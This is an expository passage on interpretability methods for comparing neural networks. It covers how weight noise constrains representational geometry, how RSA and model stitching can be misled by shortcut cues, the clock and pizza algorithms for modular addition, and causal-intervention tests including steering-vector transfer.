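A network can solve the same task with very different arrangements of its hidden activations. Braun and colleagues arranged the hidden activations for a set of items in the shape of an elephant while the network still solved its task. They also arranged the activations of a ReLU network trained to recognise handwritten digits, so that its activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before.

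Trained networks do not normally contain elephants, so something must restrict their geometry. Braun and colleagues show that robustness to noise in the weights is one possible cause. Take a network with one hidden unit, whose incoming weight is c and whose outgoing weight is 1/c. Its output equals its input for any c. If we add independent noise with variance σ² to both weights, the expected squared error for an input of 1 is

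σ²(c² + 1/c²) + σ⁴.

For small σ, the error is about 2σ² when c = 1 but about 100σ² when c = 10. Noise in the input has the same effect for every c, because the network passes it through unchanged.

In the general case, with suitably scaled noise in the weights, the extra error grows with ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖². All solutions that minimise this sum have the same table of inner products, which the task's data fully determine. Robustness to input noise and good performance on new data do not fix the table in this way. The ReLU networks behaved similarly. When the researchers rescaled units or added redundant ones without changing the function, noise in the weights generally did more damage.

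A shared geometry may therefore be evidence of a shared pressure during training, such as one from methods that keep weights small, as well as a shared task. But different pressures can lead to different geometries. Minimising ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², for example, also gives a unique table, but it generally differs from the one above unless the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. Two networks could thus compute the same function, each with a geometry fixed by the task, and still have different geometries.

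Lampinen and colleagues give an extreme example of a system that uses information without representing it in a readable geometry. In homomorphic encryption, a computer calculates with encrypted numbers and produces an encrypted result that decrypts to the correct answer. Every step uses the information in those numbers, but the scheme's designers made it as hard as possible to read from the intermediate values. Such calculations are too slow for many practical purposes, which may be one reason learned systems have simpler representations. But they show that failing to find a feature in a network's geometry doesn't prove that the network doesn't use it.

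### The same geometry from different cues

Two networks can have the same representational geometry but compute differently. For someone who wants to transfer a claim from one network to another, this is more dangerous than the reverse, because the matching geometry makes the transfer look justified. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) deliberately built such pairs of networks in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*.

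1. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs in ten classes, and measured how far apart the classes were in its activation space.
2. They added one coloured pixel to each photograph in a copy of the dataset. Its position depended on the class, and classes that were close together in the first network had pixels that were close together in the image.
3. They trained a second network on the altered photographs. It classified them perfectly, but without the pixel its accuracy was close to chance, so it had learned to rely on the pixel.
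4. They compared the two networks with RSA.

The score was about as high as for two normally trained networks when the photographs contained the pixels, and low when they didn't. It was also much lower for networks trained with pixel positions that did not follow the first network's distances. Dujmović and colleagues call the misleading match a mimic effect, and the dependence on test images a modulation effect.

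They obtained similar results with brain recordings. Networks that relied on a small patch matched activity in the visual cortex of macaques as well as networks trained on natural images did. Real data might rarely contain a cue arranged to copy another system's distances, so for a comparison with human brain recordings, the researchers arranged the pixels only by category. They put animate and inanimate things in separate areas and grouped faces and bodies within the animate area. The network that relied on these pixels again scored as well as a normally trained one, but the score dropped when the positions were random.

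Natural cues could easily have this kind of arrangement. Suppose one network identifies languages by their letters and accents, and another by their grammar. Related languages tend to be similar in both respects, so both networks might place French near Spanish and far from Finnish. Their geometries would match on ordinary text, but French typed without accents could mislead only the first. Dujmović and colleagues claim only that a high score cannot rule out such cues, not that they explain the similarities in published studies.

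They also discuss how holists about meaning could reply that two systems with the same geometry represent the same things by definition, whatever cues they use. But the modulation effect is a problem even for holists, because the same two networks have matching geometry on one set of images and not on another. A defender of the structural reading would have to say which inputs count. If those inputs included French without accents, the two language networks would differ in geometry.

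### Stitching networks that use different information

Stitching seems better suited to claims about function, but it can also mislead. Smith and colleagues, who stitched a colour network into a digit network, got similar results on harder tasks. They connected the lower layers of a network trained on photographs to the upper layers of one trained on birdsong recordings, and the combined network sorted photographs into ten classes with up to 88% accuracy. The birdsong network was 78% accurate on its own task.

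They also stitched a digit network to itself with the labels shifted by one, so the map had to make the upper layers classify a 7 as an 8. This also worked, especially in later layers, even though the network must represent 7 and 8 differently to tell them apart. Stitching did not always succeed. Its accuracy fell when they added more noise to artificial clusters of activations, which supports the explanation that stitching works largely because the clusters are well separated.

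*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* tests whether two networks, A and B, ignore the same differences between inputs. It stitches A into B with a map from a layer of A to a layer of B, trained on artificial images. Each image starts as random noise and is adjusted until A's layer responds almost exactly as it does to a real photograph, though the two may look nothing alike to a person. The method trains the map to reproduce B's responses to these images, then tests the combined network on real photographs. If A and B rely on the same information, B should also respond to the artificial image as it does to the photograph. If A's layer responds to only one pixel, the two images may have little else in common, and B's responses will be useless for training the map.

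With ordinary stitching, a network that relied on class-dependent pixels appeared highly similar to a normal network in the deep layers. With the artificial images, the two networks' agreement soon fell to chance, while networks that differed only in their seeds stayed much closer. The method has been tried only on image classifiers, and no independent measure of functional similarity exists to check it against.

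### Two ways to add on a clock face

In these examples, the networks differ in which information they use. Networks can also use the same information, arrange it the same way and still process it differently. The best-studied case is modular addition, where numbers return to 0 when they reach a set value, called the modulus, much as hours start over on a clock. With a modulus of 12, 9 + 5 = 2.

Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a small transformer trained on modular addition placed the numbers around circles in its activation space and added their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues called this algorithm the clock and reported another, the pizza, in a transformer with fixed rather than learned attention. Both algorithms start by mapping each number a to the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p, p is the modulus and k is a whole number that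 differs from circle to circle. For p = 12 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 30 degrees apart.

The clock multiplies coordinates to add the two angles. For 9 + 5, the angles are 270 and 150 degrees, and their sum of 420 degrees is the same direction as 60 degrees, the position of 2. The pizza instead takes the midpoint of the two points, which lies inside the circle, and doubles the midpoint's angle. The table shows four sums that all equal 2.

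| Sum | Angles | Clock: added angles | Pizza: angle of midpoint | Pizza: distance of midpoint from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 30°, 30° | 60° | 30° | 1 |
| 0 + 2 | 0°, 60° | 60° | 30° | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 270°, 150° | 420°, or 60° | 210° | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 300°, 120° | 420°, or 60° | None | 0 |

Doubling either 30 or 210 degrees gives the direction of 2. In the last row, the two numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no angle. The same happens for 11 + 5, which should give 4, so a pizza with only this circle can't distinguish the two sums.

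The scores for each possible answer c reflect this weakness:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are normally highest for the right answer, but the pizza's scores shrink as the two numbers approach opposite positions. Zhong and colleagues used p = 59, so no two numbers are exactly opposite, but many pairs are close to it. When they kept only one circle at a time in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, and the clock formula about 75%.

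Several circles can compensate for the weakness, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close on another. The pizza network's overall accuracy was 91% with three circles but fell to 33% with one. With one circle, it got every sum wrong at certain differences between the two numbers. The clock network did not fail this way at any difference.

Both networks represent single numbers as points on a circle, so someone who compared only those representations might conclude that the networks work in the same way. Comparing how they represent pairs of numbers could reveal the difference. The clock adds the angles, which puts 1 + 1 and 9 + 5 at the same point, while the pizza takes midpoints, which are on opposite sides of the centre for these two pairs. Matching geometry in one layer therefore doesn't show that the next layer uses it in the same way.

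### One algorithm or two

In a 2023 paper on a toy model of universality, Chughtai and colleagues looked for an algorithm that covered more than modular addition. They studied networks that learned to combine elements of mathematical groups, such as the numbers on a clock face or the ways to reorder a list. They proposed that networks represent each element as a matrix and multiply the matrices. All their networks seemed to use this method, but the matrices they learned varied between training runs. This supports the weak form of the universality hypothesis better than the strong one.

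Others disputed even the general method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that Stander and colleagues trained networks to reorder lists under the same conditions and found a different mechanism, which relied on cosets. For modular addition, cosets are sets of equally spaced numbers such as 2, 5, 8 and 11.

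McCracken and colleagues argue that clock and pizza networks also rely on sets of this kind and are both versions of one abstract algorithm. The algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us split one addition into smaller ones. For a modulus of 12, we can separately add the remainders after division by 3 and by 4.

1. 9 and 5 have remainders 0 and 2 after division by 3, so the answer has remainder 2. It must be 2, 5, 8 or 11.
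2. 9 and 5 both have remainder 1 after division by 4, so the answer has remainder 2. It must be 2, 6 or 10.
3. The only number in both sets is 2.

A neuron whose activity follows a cosine wave can pick out a set of equally spaced numbers if the wave repeats every three or four numbers. A wave that completes five cycles over the 12 numbers might instead be strongest at 0, weaker at 5 and 7, weaker still at 2 and 10, and zero or negative elsewhere. These five numbers are not equally spaced, but they are neighbours if we go round the clock in steps of five: 2, 7, 0, 5, 10. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Approximate cosets work even for prime moduli such as 59, which have no smaller factors except 1.

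In their account, each group of neurons has its own frequency and favours an approximate coset that contains the right answer. Adding the groups' outputs singles out that answer. They prove that, under a simplified model of the neurons, the number of frequencies needed for a clear result grows only logarithmically with the modulus. Experiments confirmed this growth in clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks. One exception is a network with a single hidden layer and a separate input unit for every number, which learns all the available frequencies.

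Whether clock and pizza are one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the description includes.

| Description | Which networks fit it |
|---|---|
| Adds numbers modulo 59 | Both |
| Combines evidence from several frequencies | Both |
| Represents single numbers on circles | Both |
| Multiplies coordinates to add angles | Clock |
| Gives weaker scores for nearly opposite numbers on a circle | Pizza |
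| Uses the circles with k = 3, 17 and 44 | One pizza network that Zhong and colleagues analysed |

The abstract description excludes some networks, such as one that had memorised all 3,481 sums modulo 59. Researchers can use it to predict roughly how many frequencies a new network will learn, but to predict what happens when someone removes all but one circle, they need to know whether the network is a clock or a pizza. McCracken and colleagues compare this to a search method that one program implements with a linked list and another with a queue. A claim about the method applies to both programs, but a claim about how the list behaves applies only to the first.

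They see the findings on reordering lists as consistent with their account, since exact cosets are a special case of approximate ones. But their proofs cover only modular addition, and they leave a universal algorithm for other groups as a hypothesis to test.

### Comparing networks by intervention

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing descriptions like these. A researcher proposes a simple causal model and links each of its variables to a part of the network. For modular addition, the model might have one intermediate variable S, the sum of the two inputs, which then determines the answer. The researcher runs the network on 9 + 5, records the value of the part that supposedly holds S, and inserts it while the network processes 1 + 3. If the causal model is right, the network's answer changes from 4 to 2. Repeating this for many pairs of inputs shows how accurately the causal model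 describes the network.

Two networks that pass the same tests share an algorithm at the model's level of detail, regardless of their geometries. This model does not specify how a network computes S, so both a clock network and a pizza network could pass. A more detailed model, with variables for the products of coordinates, would distinguish them.

*Model Alignment Search* (2025) extends such exchanges to pairs of networks. It learns linear maps that align a subspace of network A with a subspace of network B, so that a value from a run of A can replace the corresponding value in a run of B. If B behaves as though it had computed that value itself, the two subspaces have the same causal role in the tested task. Unlike ordinary stitching, the exchange leaves the rest of B's activation unchanged.

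Shortcuts remain a problem, because swapping a value that tracks accents can give the same result as swapping one that tracks French, unless the test includes French text without accents.

Interventions also test only the candidates already found. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers often choose candidates with methods that favour large variance, and so may confirm one mechanism and overlook another. A strong intervention on one feature can overwhelm the contributions of others and make that feature look like the only cause of a behaviour.

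### Moving a steering direction to another network

Researchers add a steering direction to a network's activations to change its behaviour. Transferring the direction to another network is a simple test of whether representations with the same geometry also play the same causal role. The results described earlier are mixed. Murphy and Brostow's rotated word directions worked well between language models but much less well between language models and image classifiers, and Chen and colleagues' directions for answering in a particular language transferred well only for some languages.

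A transfer can fail even if the second network has the feature, and one possible reason is that the vector has the wrong strength. Suppose the difference that represents French is 3 along A's French direction and 1 along B's. A rotation preserves length, so it would carry A's vector into B at three times the right strength. In the experiment with binary digits, a very large push along the hard property's direction also changed the answers about the easy one. A researcher should therefore try several strengths and check for side effects before concluding anything about B.

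A successful transfer shows only that B's later layers respond when someone pushes activations along the direction. B might never use the direction when it processes French text without that intervention. To establish that it does, experiments must also show that French text moves B's activations along the direction, and that removing this movement changes B's behavior.

### Same structure and same causal role

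These tests suggest a narrower structural reading, on which "A has a feature for French" is about any system where French has the same place in the representational structure and the same causal role. The network that relies on single pixels would not share a normal network's features for objects, however closely their geometries match. A clock network and a pizza network would share a feature if the claim is that circles of numbers help to produce the sum, but not if the claim is that the network multiplies the coordinates. The claim therefore has to specify the causal role in enough detail to decide such cases.

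A claim about any system with the same structure also has to define that structure loosely enough to include networks that do the same computation with a different geometry. A network whose activations form the shape of an elephant may use its French feature exactly as network A does, but requiring equal distances between activations would exclude it. The claim could instead require a match only in the relations that the network uses, as some philosophers propose, but identifying those relations also takes interventions.

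The main drawback is that every new system needs its own tests. A matching geometry suggests where to look for B's French direction, but a researcher still has to test that direction with suitable texts and interventions. The claim may be true of many networks that nobody has examined, but matching geometry alone does not establish it for any of them.
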